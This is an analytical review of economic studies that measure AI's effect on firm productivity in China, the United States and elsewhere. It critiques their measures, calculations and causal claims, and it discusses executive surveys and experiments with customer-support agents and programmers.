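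The three parts of the combined index also seem to measure different things. The spread of the index suggests an average correlation of only about 0.1 between them, so how much a company writes about AI would be a weak predictor of whether it hires people to work on it.

### Losses in a study that reports gains

Zeng and colleagues estimate TFP with Wooldridge's method and relate it to AI capability in the year before. Because they control for each company's lasting traits, they are in effect comparing companies with themselves over time. Their main result is:

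**Change in log TFP per unit of AI capability = −0.0299 + 0.0157 × readiness**

In a second version, a company's readiness changes only when its fields become more integrated with AI across all Chinese patents, not when the company moves into new fields. The coefficients in this version are −0.0572 and 0.0480. The table converts the coefficients from both versions into the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI capability.

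| Readiness of the company's fields | TFP a year later, main version | TFP a year later, second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.9% | −3.6% |
| Average (0.48) | −1.4% | −2.1% |
| 1, the maximum | −0.9% | −0.6% |

Zeng and colleagues estimate a negative effect of AI on TFP at every possible level of readiness, although they write that AI's overall effect is positive where readiness is high. The estimated effect turns positive only for sales per employee in the second version, where it reaches 0.3% at maximum readiness. Their figures do support a smaller loss in fields that are readier for AI, but even this is uncertain in the main version, where the coefficient on readiness is significant only at the 10% level.

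These losses are about as large as the 1.3% and 1.9% found in American manufacturing, but they are weak evidence that AI caused a dip. Researchers count computers and software as capital when they calculate TFP, so a company that has just bought many of them will have lower TFP until its output catches up, whether or not any of them runs AI.

Zeng and colleagues also use the number of AI policies in a company's province as an instrumental variable. This makes the estimates 10 to 20 times larger, and they conclude that the true effects are larger than the ordinary estimates suggest. Taken literally, one standard deviation more AI capability would cut TFP by about a third at a company of average readiness. As with the 44% loss at American factories, a more likely explanation is that the instrument barely affects AI use, which magnifies the bias from any other difference between provinces. The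 test for a weak instrument gives 8.1, below the usual rule of thumb of 10.

Provinces that promote AI may also help companies in other ways. To check this, Zeng and colleagues looked at companies without AI staff or AI assets and found no sign that the policies affected their productivity. But nearly every listed company owns computers or software, so this test can have included only a few companies, and they were probably unusual.

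### AI patents and a large arithmetic error

何 and 郭 (He and Guo, 2026), in *人工智能技术创新与企业全要素生产率*, measure AI by patents instead. They use 30,379 yearly observations of listed companies outside finance and information technology from 2010 to 2022. The companies have about 6,100 employees on average. He and Guo labelled 10,000 patents by hand, asking ChatGPT about the ambiguous ones, and used 9,000 to train a classifier based on the language model BERT. The classifier was right on 92–95% of the other 1,000, compared with about 85% for a keyword search.

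Their examples show why keywords fail. A search for "robot" picks up a patent for an undersea pipeline structure because it mentions protecting the structure from passing underwater robots. Another patent covers a device that uses AI to measure people's height from video of their faces, but it contains none of the usual AI keywords.

Accuracy alone is a weak test, though. If only 5% of patents concern AI, a classifier that labels every patent "not AI" is right 95% of the time. Researchers also need to know how many of the patents labelled as AI are really about AI, and how many AI patents the classifier misses.

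He and Guo report that 10% more AI innovation raises TFP by about 8.2%. Their regression relates TFP to the logarithm of the number of AI patents plus one, with a coefficient of 0.0549 using Olley and Pakes's method and 0.0511 using Levinsohn and Petrin's. To get 8.2%, they multiply 0.0549 by 10 and divide by average TFP, 6.72. But that average appears to be a logarithm already, and a 10% increase changes the logarithm of patents by about 0.095, not by 10. The correct calculation is:

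**0.0549 × 0.095 = 0.0052, or about 0.5%**

The reported effect is therefore about 16 times too large. A company that goes from no AI patents to one would have about 4% higher TFP, which is plausible for a company that has invented something useful.

AI may not be the cause of the higher TFP. The regression doesn't control for a company's other patents, so AI patents may simply mark years in which it was inventing a lot. He and Guo's results for AI design patents suggest this. Design patents protect how a product looks, so they should do little for production, yet their coefficient is 0.044, almost the same as the 0.046 for utility models, which protect practical improvements. He and Guo conclude that AI design patents don't effectively raise TFP, but the coefficient is statistically insignificant only because its margin of error is wider.

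Patents also record who invents AI, not who uses it. If a camera maker patents a vision system and sells it to 50 factories, the camera maker's patent count rises but the factories' counts don't.

### Word counts at listed manufacturers

*Effects of Digital–Intelligent Transformation on Total Factor Productivity in the Manufacturing Industry* (2025) uses annual reports from 2001 to 2023. For each company and year, it counts 73 AI words and 76 digitalisation words, then multiplies the two logarithms:

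**Index = log(1 + AI words) × log(1 + digitalisation words)**

The digitalisation list has its own category for AI technology, so an AI word can count twice. A manufacturer that writes about machine vision but nothing digital can score zero. The index can't separate AI from digitalisation, and the study doesn't claim to do so.

The study reports a significant gain in TFP with both Olley and Pakes's and Levinsohn and Petrin's methods. It controls for year, province and industry but not for each company's lasting traits, so well-run companies that write long, modern-sounding reports will raise the estimate. With an instrumental variable, the coefficient is 0.144. If one report contains three AI words and seven digitalisation words and the next contains seven of each, the index rises from 2.88 to 4.32. With that coefficient, the four extra AI words imply 23% higher TFP.

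The instrument is the share of employees who work in research and development. The study assumes that research staff affect TFP only through digital and AI projects, but much of their work is designing better products and processes. That other work alone could explain the size of the estimate.

The study, like He and Guo, also runs a check based on *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan the government published in 2015. Companies in the plan's ten favoured sectors improved more afterwards than other companies did. But the plan offered them general financial and institutional support, so the comparison at best measures the effect of the whole plan.

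*AI-Driven Productivity Gains* (2023), a study of Chinese manufacturing, reports an even larger effect, with each 1% increase in AI penetration raising TFP by 14.2%. If that estimate is taken literally, a 5% increase would nearly double a firm's output from the same inputs.

In *The sustainability payoff of AI*, Jian, Lu and colleagues combine job, spending, patent and text data into what they describe as a continuous score of AI intensity. With all controls, they estimate an effect on TFP of about 11%. The score runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.3643. A score with that range and mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.4812, and only if every value is 0 or 1. The published standard deviation is exactly 0.4812, so the 11% is the estimated difference in TFP between companies labelled as AI users and the rest. It doesn't measure the effect of using AI more intensively.

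### Talk, subsidies and digitalisation

Companies use annual reports partly to promote themselves. In *“多言寡行”的数字化转型披露能否被投资者识别？*, 黄, 杜 and colleagues (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared what listed companies wrote about digital technology between 2006 and 2021 with what they invested in it. They link talk that exceeded investment to a motive to manipulate the company's market value, and find that investors were slow to notice and overpriced the shares.

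The effect on TFP estimates depends on when companies write about AI. If the exaggeration is random, it pushes the estimated effect of AI towards zero. If companies write more about AI in good years, when sales are high relative to their staff and machines, this creates an apparent gain that fades as business returns to normal. *Effects of Digital–Intelligent Transformation* finds a similar pattern, the opposite of a productivity J-curve, in which the estimated gain shrinks over three years and is no longer significant in the fourth. The paper attributes this to older technology giving companies less of an advantage as competitors catch up, which is also possible.

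Subsidies give companies another reason to use the words that these measures count. *政府引导、政策赋能与企业数字化转型* (李, 韦 and 顾 [Li, Wei and Gu], 2024) finds that government policies for the digital economy raise listed companies' measured digital transformation, partly by giving them resources and partly by sending a signal. This is only indirect evidence of a measurement problem, because companies may have used the money to buy more technology.

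The overlap with general digitalisation is easier to show. *The impact of digital transformation on corporate total factor productivity* also counts words in the annual reports of listed Chinese manufacturers and estimates TFP with Levinsohn and Petrin's method, but it labels the word count digital transformation rather than AI. A review, *Machine Learning for Quality Control in the Food Industry*, describes a similar study of 194 listed food processors that found higher TFP among AI adopters. That study dated adoption by phrases such as "intelligent production line", which could describe a line with conventional automation and no AI.

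Researchers in China disagree about how much these problems matter. 冯, 吕 and 赵 (Feng, Lü and Zhao, 2024), in *热点之下的冷思考*, argue that defects in the common measures of digital transformation are seriously holding back quantitative research. 钟 and 李 (Zhong and Li, 2024), in *企业数字化转型*, argue that text analysis of annual reports is still one of the more reasonable methods. Their view has some support, since few other sources cover every listed company every year.

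*企业数字化转型的测度难题* attributes many of the conflicts between studies to poor measures. It uses hand-labelled sentences from annual reports to train several language models, which classify the remaining sentences and take account of context that a word count ignores. In cross-checks against other data, the resulting index was more accurate than earlier ones. Higher scores on the index were linked to better financial performance, but only among companies that had been performing poorly. The study did not test TFP.

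For American companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) extracts paragraphs that contain AI words and then grades each company from 1 to 5. A company that mentions no current use of AI gets a 1, however often it writes about AI's future. *企业数字化转型的融资价值* takes a more direct approach and adds up what companies spent on digital investment projects. Spending is harder to inflate than wording, although it misses AI that comes free with other software.

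### TFP that counts energy and emissions

Ordinary TFP ignores pollution, so a factory that spends money to cut its emissions looks less productive. To include energy or emissions, researchers often use data envelopment analysis, which compares each factory with the best performers in the data and doesn't need a formula for how inputs turn into output.

Suppose three factories make the same quantity of the same product:

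| Factory | Energy | Labour | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 40 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 0.75 |

Running A's process for half the output and B's for the other half would take 15 units of energy and 30 of labour. That is 25% less of both than C uses, so C scores 0.75. The Malmquist index tracks such scores from year to year and combines how far a factory has moved towards the best performers with how far the best performers have themselves improved.

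*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Energy Efficiency of Manufacturing Companies?* uses this index for Chinese manufacturers and treats a positive link between AI and the index as evidence that AI improves energy efficiency. That doesn't follow, because the index covers all inputs together. If factory C cuts its labour from 40 to 30 and uses the same amount of energy, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

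This measure treats emissions as an unwanted output. Suppose two factories use the same inputs, and one makes 100 units with 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide while the other makes 120 units with 40 tonnes. The first could both raise its output by 20% and cut its emissions by 20%, so its gap with the second is 20%. If AI lets it emit 45 tonnes for the same output, the gap shrinks, but its ordinary TFP stays the same.

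Both kinds of score depend heavily on the best performers, so if one factory underreports its energy use, every factory compared with it gets a worse score.

Despite its title, *The sustainability payoff of AI* leaves emissions out of its measures of TFP. Jian and colleagues calculate company TFP from output, capital, labour and intermediate inputs, and regional TFP from value added, capital and hours. They account for green technology separately, through a measure of green innovation. Their 11% TFP gain therefore doesn't account for any change in the AI users' emissions.

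## American listed companies from 2010 to 2024

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measure AI investment at American listed companies by the share of employees with AI skills, because a company can mention AI in its annual report more easily than it can hire AI specialists. They found that a one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share from 2018 to 2024 was associated with 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth over the six years and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. They found no such link in the previous decade.

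The evidence that companies with growing AI teams did better after 2018 looks fairly strong. It is much less certain that AI made them 7.5% more efficient, because higher prices, more skilled staff and assets missing from the accounts could each explain part of that figure.

### Counting people with AI skills

This way of measuring AI comes from *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). It uses two sources, which Fedyk describes in *AI, Firms, and Workers* (2024). One is 180 million online job advertisements, which list the skills employers want. The other is 535 million career profiles from around the world, with people's job histories, skills, patents and publications. The advertisements help identify AI skills, since a skill that employers usually request together with machine learning is probably an AI skill too. The profiles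 show who has these skills and where they work.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and the profiles show 20 people with AI skills in 2018 and 70 in 2024. Its AI share has risen by half a percentage point, from 0.2% to 0.7%. The profiles show the people the company hired, including specialists who joined when it bought their employer, while job advertisements alone would show only that it wanted such people. The profiles covered 64% of American employees in 2018.

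AI specialists are rare. Charts in *AI and Big Holdings Data* (Babina 2024), presented to central bankers, show that they made up at most about 0.3% of workers in the profiles in 2018, and AI jobs at most about 0.8% of advertisements. A small change in staff therefore has to account for a large change in productivity. If the company in the example has value added of $2 billion, and its 50 extra specialists amount to one standard deviation, a 7.5% gain is worth $150 million a year, or $3 million for each specialist. That is possible if thousands of colleagues use what the specialists build, but we would also expect to see it if companies that hire AI specialists also spend heavily on cloud computing, data and AI bought from other companies.

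The measure misses AI that a company buys without hiring specialists. A programmer can use the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor without having any AI skills to list on a résumé, and so can a clerk who uses a chatbot all day. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied the two coding assistants using records of 200 million work events. They found moderate gains in code activity and completed tasks without a loss of quality, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies studies of AI in organisations.

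Firms usually get AI by buying it. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues surveyed American executives and found that the typical firm using AI shows little capital deepening. They take this as a sign that the firm mostly rents intangible capital.

Listed companies are unusual because many are large enough to employ an AI team and spread its cost over a lot of output. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of British firms with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, against 24% of those with fewer than ten. The 7.5 points may therefore be a poor guide to a 50-person machine shop that subscribes to scheduling software.

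### Growth came before productivity

In the 2010s, AI seems to have made companies bigger before it made them more productive. Babina and colleagues (2024) found that companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and that larger companies accounted for most of this growth.

Such growth need not raise productivity. If a company uses AI to design a new product, and its sales, staff and other inputs all grow by 20%, its sales per worker and its TFP stay the same.

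The later gains could be a delayed return on AI. Babina writes in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a short summary for the University of Maryland, that the gains build gradually over several years. AI also improved, but generative AI can explain only part of the change, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when most of the six years had passed. To separate delay from better technology, researchers could check whether companies that hired AI staff early in the 2010s pulled ahead after 2018 even if they hired few more later.

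The gain works out at about 1.2% a year for TFP and 1.0% for sales per worker. It is slightly odd that TFP grew more. When output means value added, the two are related as follows:

**Growth in output per worker = TFP growth + capital share × growth in capital per worker**

With a capital share of 0.3, the published figures would mean that capital per worker grew about 4 percentage points less at companies with one standard deviation more AI growth (6.2 = 7.5 − 0.3 × 4.3). Aldasoro and colleagues inferred the opposite for Europe, where they attributed productivity gains to capital deepening. The 1.3-point gap between the two American figures could come from their margins of error or from a difference in how they measure output. But the companies may also have been replacing machines and buildings on the balance sheet with rented computing and other assets that do not appear there.

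### Organisation capital

Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to one such asset, organisation capital. This is company-specific knowledge held in systems, data and procedures, so it stays when an employee leaves. For example, a company gains organisation capital when its AI team builds a system that checks every new contract against the company's past disputes. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise one contract only saves the company an hour.

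Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, a summary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The researchers used job descriptions to identify these jobs. Among AI jobs the share rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while among other jobs it stayed at around a third. The productivity gains came mainly with the AI jobs that build organisation capital, and they were especially large at companies that started with little of it.

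The link between productivity and this kind of AI job is useful evidence, because if AI hiring were only a sign of a fashionable or wealthy company, AI jobs that build nothing lasting should predict productivity about as well. However, a job description records what an employer hopes someone will do. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer will usually mention building systems, whether or not anyone ends up using them.

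This explanation also relies on a very small number of AI jobs. In the example company, about 41 of the 70 AI specialists (58%) hold jobs that build organisation capital, as do about 3,080 of the other 9,930 employees (31%). AI specialists therefore hold only 1.3% of these jobs. Either each of them builds far more organisation capital than a colleague in another job, or their arrival coincides with a reorganisation that involves many other people.

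If organisation capital is the explanation, part of the gain isn't really TFP growth, because the accounts usually leave this asset out. Suppose that by 2024 a company's uncounted AI systems contribute 3% of its value added. Then 3 of the 7.5 points are a return on earlier investment and would count as capital deepening in complete accounts.

*The Productivity J-Curve* shows that the error goes the other way while companies are still building up such assets. The share of AI jobs that build organisation capital was rising up to 2024, so many companies were probably still building them, and their measured TFP may have been too low. The published figures don't show which error was larger.

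### Did AI cause the gain?

Babina, He and Jiang checked whether acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, industry shocks or the pandemic could explain the result. According to Long, none of them does, and the result also holds with other measures of AI and productivity. The check on earlier trends matters most for selection, because companies that were already improving faster before they hired AI staff might have continued to do so through 2024 even without AI.

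But a company may make other changes when it starts hiring AI staff. Suppose two companies have the same productivity growth until 2018. One then appoints a new chief executive, who hires an AI team and closes two weak divisions that used 10% of the company's inputs and brought in 5% of its sales. Its sales per unit of input rise by 5.6% (95 ÷ 90 = 1.056) even if the AI team achieves nothing. This rise could not be predicted from the company's earlier trend or its industry's trends.

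Good organisation could also lead companies to adopt AI, rather than result from it. Coyle and colleagues found that organisational capital is more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies, and that firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI. The American finding that companies with little organisation capital gained most is some evidence against this explanation, since if it were right, well-organised companies should have gained most. The finding doesn't rule out the explanation that a new chief executive was responsible, since the new chief executive may well have arrived because the company was badly organised.

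Differences in staff are another possible cause. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* reports that American firms with more highly educated workers invested more in AI, and that their workforces then became even more educated. Company accounts give the number of employees but not their qualifications, so TFP calculated from them includes the effect of a better-educated workforce. For example, if graduates are paid 60% more than others because they produce more, and their share of staff rises from 40% to 45%, the quality of labour rises by 2.4%. If labour accounts for 65% of value added, that adds 1.6 points to measured TFP, or about a fifth of the 7.5.

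Technology companies could also produce most of the result even when researchers compare companies only within the same industry, because a regression gives more weight to industries where AI hiring varies more. Suppose a fifth of the companies are in technology, and growth in the AI share varies three times as much among them as among the rest. The weights depend on the square of that variation, so technology gets a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the other industries get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Technology then has 69% of the total weight, and the regression could show a clear gain even if AI did nothing for the other companies.

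The 2024 study is less open to this objection because it concentrates on companies that use AI rather than those that invent it, and Babina's charts show AI-skilled employment growing in every industry. But its result is about growth and new products. Neither Long nor Babina gives a separate productivity figure for companies outside technology or for manufacturers. We therefore can't assume that the 7.5-point figure applies to factories, especially as McElheran and colleagues found early losses at American plants. The two results are compatible, because a manufacturer with an AI team at headquarters may gain from better forecasts and product designs while a plant that has just installed machine vision is still losing output.

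### More output or higher prices

TFP calculated from sales rises when a company charges more, as with the pump factories in the first section. A company needs to raise its prices only 1.2% a year faster than its industry to gain 7.5% in this way over six years. This is a serious possibility because American prices rose much faster in 2021 and 2022 than in the 2010s, and some companies could more easily raise prices enough to cover their higher costs, or by even more. If companies with AI teams had more of this pricing power, their apparent productivity gain would show up after 2018 and not before. Controls for industry shocks remove price rises shared by a whole industry, but not differences in price rises between competitors.

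Profit margins can't show whether a company has become more efficient or raised its prices. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $80 to make. If AI makes production 5% more efficient, the cost falls to $76.19 and the margin rises from 20% to 23.8%. If the company instead raises the price by 5%, to $105, the margin also rises to 23.8%, but the company uses as many inputs for each product as before. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know how many units the company sold.

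The gains appear to come through sales rather than lower costs. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 American listed companies with patents between 2011 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI became more productive and more valuable and spent more on research, but their operating costs did not change significantly. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) likewise describe new products as the main way AI has helped companies grow across industries.

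New products make prices harder to interpret. If a company uses AI to develop a better pump and charges 10% more for it, an industry price index can't separate the part of the increase that reflects quality from the part that reflects market power. Goraya's model in *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* gives a reason for caution. As production relies more on software and other intangible capital in the model, differences in revenue productivity between firms widen, while the productivity of the whole economy falls.

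*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures sales and the number of orders separately. It covers small sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software they use. Compared with similar sellers, those that adopted it raised their monthly sales by 51.6% and their number of orders by 47.0%. The average order was therefore worth only about 3% more (1.516 ÷ 1.470 = 1.031), and even that could reflect larger orders rather than higher prices. Sellers also spent less staff time on each order. The results show that AI can raise sales mainly through quantity, at least where customers can easily compare prices, but an American listed company with few competitors might use its AI differently.

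### Invention, use and in-house skill

None of the Chinese sellers needed to employ an AI specialist, so a researcher who counted AI skills would have recorded zero for all of them. In a full review of such differences, also titled *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that AI datasets can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things, such as inventing AI rather than using it, or building capability in-house rather than outsourcing.

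One company might patent an inspection camera that uses AI, a car maker's engineers might train a model to find defects, and a parts factory might buy the camera. Patent data may identify only the camera company. Data on employees' skills will probably identify the camera company and the car maker. A survey about AI use should identify all three, provided the factory's manager knows the camera contains AI.

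Studies of these different groups give different answers. Marioni, Rincon-Aznar and Venturini (2024) studied firms in 15 EU countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that those with AI patents became more productive after developing the technology. *Waiting for Takeoff*, by the Canadian policy institute The Dais, examined firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021 and found no significant link between adoption and either the level or the growth of TFP one to two years later.

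| What counts as AI | Study | Firms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI patents | Marioni and others | 15 EU countries, 2011–2019 | Higher TFP after the invention |
| Employees with AI skills | Babina and colleagues | US listed companies, 2018–2024 | 7.5 points more TFP growth per standard deviation |
| AI use | The Dais | Canadian adopters of 2020–2021 | No significant link with TFP after one to two years |

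The American and Canadian results are not enough to conclude that firms benefit from building AI but not from buying it, though the French results also suggested this. The Canadian study looked only one or two years ahead, while the American gains took several years to build up. The categories also overlap, since an AI specialist on the payroll may spend most of the week adapting a vendor's model. *From the firm- to the application-level* classes the 2024 study by Babina and colleagues as one that does not separate firms that develop AI from those that buy it.

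Different definitions of AI may also explain why the American gains seem so far from what managers report. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity over the past three years. Most of those firms could be using AI without having built anything lasting around it.

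## Gains people report and gains that can be measured

Executives who say AI has raised productivity usually report a larger gain than their own answers about revenue and employment imply. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI imply a gain of 0.6%.

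Baslandze and colleagues think the missing revenue will arrive later. Some of it may, but the executives probably also overestimate what AI has done. In one experiment, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

### Three figures from one questionnaire

The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. It asked how AI had changed the firm's output per worker, revenue, employment and capital over the past 12 months, and how it would change them over the next 12. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers took the midpoint of each range. The answer about output per worker is the reported gain. The other answers give two more figures:

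**Implied gain = change in revenue − change in employment**

**TFP gain = implied gain − capital share × (change in capital − change in employment)**

Suppose a manufacturer's finance chief says that AI raised output per worker by 5.1–10%, raised revenue and capital by 1–5% each, and left employment unchanged. At the midpoints of these ranges, the reported gain in output per worker is about 7.5%, while the gain implied by revenue and employment is 3%. With the capital share of 0.4 that the researchers use for manufacturing, the TFP gain is 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8%.

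| Average gain attributed to AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported by the executive | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| TFP, after capital deepening | 0.5% | 1.5% |

None of these figures comes from company accounts. Even the implied gain depends on an executive's opinion of how much revenue the firm would have lost without AI.

The averages also don't show how many firms gained nothing. In the survey's *Internet Appendix* (2026), the median for 2025 is zero on all three measures. For 2026, the median reported gain is 3%, but the median implied gain is still zero. The main paper labels its implied gains for 2026, 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones, as medians, but they are almost certainly averages, since weighting them by the number of firms gives 1.8%.

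In the March version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain for 2025 at about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing. Among firms that had invested in AI or planned to, the gain expected for 2026 ranged from 1.8% in manufacturing to 3.3% in finance. The survey groups manufacturing with construction, mining and utilities.

Capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain, because most firms rent their AI. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. In the 1990s computer boom, by contrast, firms bought equipment, and capital deepening contributed about as much to labour productivity as TFP did.

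The formula counts only capital and labour, so TFP includes whatever an AI subscription contributes, as in the invented factory. This error is currently tiny for most firms. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and median revenue was $46 million, so the omitted input is worth less than 0.1% of sales. Leaving out materials and other purchases matters more. If they grow in line with revenue, the TFP figure is comparable with value-added TFP, and a 0.5% gain on that measure at the invented factory would be only 0.2% on gross output.

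### Late revenue or optimism

Firms may become more efficient well before they sell more. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that staff already finish some tasks faster but still spend much of their time experimenting and learning, so revenue gains come later, as in the productivity J-curve. They point out that the gain reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain expected for 2026 in all four of their broad sectors.

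This match is weak evidence, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive who overrates AI's effect on this year's output will probably overrate its effect on next year's sales. Baslandze and colleagues show that the survey's past forecasts of sales growth were fairly accurate, but executives can check forecasts of total sales against their accounts and learn from their mistakes. They cannot check their estimates of AI's effect this way, because accounts do not record what sales would have been without AI.

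The sums involved are another reason for doubt. If a firm with $46 million in revenue had the average implied gain expected for 2026, it would sell about $830,000 more with the same staff. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI. The extra revenue isn't all profit, and the spending figure leaves out employees' time, but the return would still be remarkably high.

The answer ranges could also create part of the gap. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and lowers its employment by 0.7%. Output per worker rises about 1.5%, so the executive ticks "1 to 5%" and the researchers record the midpoint, 3%. But the revenue and employment changes are each below 1%, so the executive ticks "little to no change" for both, and the gain they imply is zero. Baslandze and colleagues found that the gap remained using the lower or upper end of each range, but changes below 1% would presumably still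 have counted as zero.

Rounding can't explain the whole gap, though. If it accounts for 3 points at each affected firm, it would have to affect 40% of all firms to produce an average difference of 1.2 points, but at most half of the executives reported any gain for 2025. Most of the gap must therefore come from late revenue, optimism, or improvements that customers never pay for.

Researchers could test the first two explanations by following the same firms. If revenue is only delayed, actual sales per employee should grow faster in 2026 and 2027 at firms that reported large gains in 2025 than at similar firms.

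### Nine in ten saw no effect

The results of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues look much bleaker, with 89% of executives having seen no effect of AI on productivity in three years. It covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia over the same winter. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The two surveys agree more closely than these figures suggest. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, so the comparable American figure is the implied gain, not the reported one. At least three-quarters of the American firms had no implied gain in 2025. That is compatible with an average gain of 0.6%, which would result if 15 firms in 100 gained 4% each and the rest gained nothing.

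The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. Since 69% of firms used it and 11% of executives reported an effect, at most about 16% of the firms using AI had noticed one, which is still a small share.

The forecasts are harder to reconcile. American executives in the four-country survey were the most optimistic, but they expected a gain of only 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. The answers of those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues implied an expected gain of 1.8% in one year. The answer ranges may explain some of the gap, since an executive who expects revenue to rise by 1% is counted as expecting 3%. The samples also differ. Only 24% of the panel behind the main American survey answered its questions on AI, and executives with something to say about AI may have been more likely to reply.

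Executives may also be poorly placed to judge AI's effect on daily work. In the four-country survey, they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so most of what they know about that effect has to come from their staff.

### Support agents with an AI assistant

Experiments on individual work count what people do instead of relying on their opinions. The best-known study covers customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, and found that it raised issues resolved per hour by 15%. Some publications, such as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still give an earlier estimate of about 14%. Less experienced agents gained most, probably because the assistant passed on what the better agents already did.

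A newer study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain in speed. In a four-week trial in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer-service agents, chosen at random from 5,940 who had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter.

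Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds in a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so cutting that time by 7.9% saved about three seconds. Most of the remaining time went to things like waiting for the customer's replies or a seller's approval. The agents handled two or three chats at once. By Little's law, an agent who keeps the same number of chats open and finishes each one 1.1% sooner can handle about 1.1% more chats an hour, provided enough customers are waiting.

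Agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about 29% of chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%, still far below 15%. But Alibaba's agents handled short, standard requests about refunds and deliveries and already had a library of ready-made replies, while the agents in the earlier study dealt with longer technical problems.

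Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Quality fell among the agents with the best ratings before the trial, which measuring speed alone would not have shown. Their customers were less satisfied and came back more often. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away in other chats when they used AI, which may have interrupted a routine that worked well.

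### Programmers who thought they were faster

Most early experiments with programmers found large gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. Those with AI finished in about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that three field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% rise in completed tasks.

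The research organisation METR then ran a trial that found the opposite. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers first listed 246 real tasks, typically repairs or new features that took about two hours. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

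Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For example, if a task would take 100 minutes without AI, it would take 119 minutes with AI, but the programmer would think it would have taken 149 without it. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

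Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They already knew their projects very well, so the AI could add little, and it lacked much of their knowledge of the code bases, which averaged more than a million lines.

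The way a study counts output can reverse its result. Becker and colleagues found that programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so this is roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same work. The 26% rise in completed tasks has a milder form of this problem, because developers can split their work into smaller pieces.

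The 2025 result comes from tools that are now old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI, including agents that can work through a whole task. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates an overall time saving of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

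METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%, but if the programmer holds back those three tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

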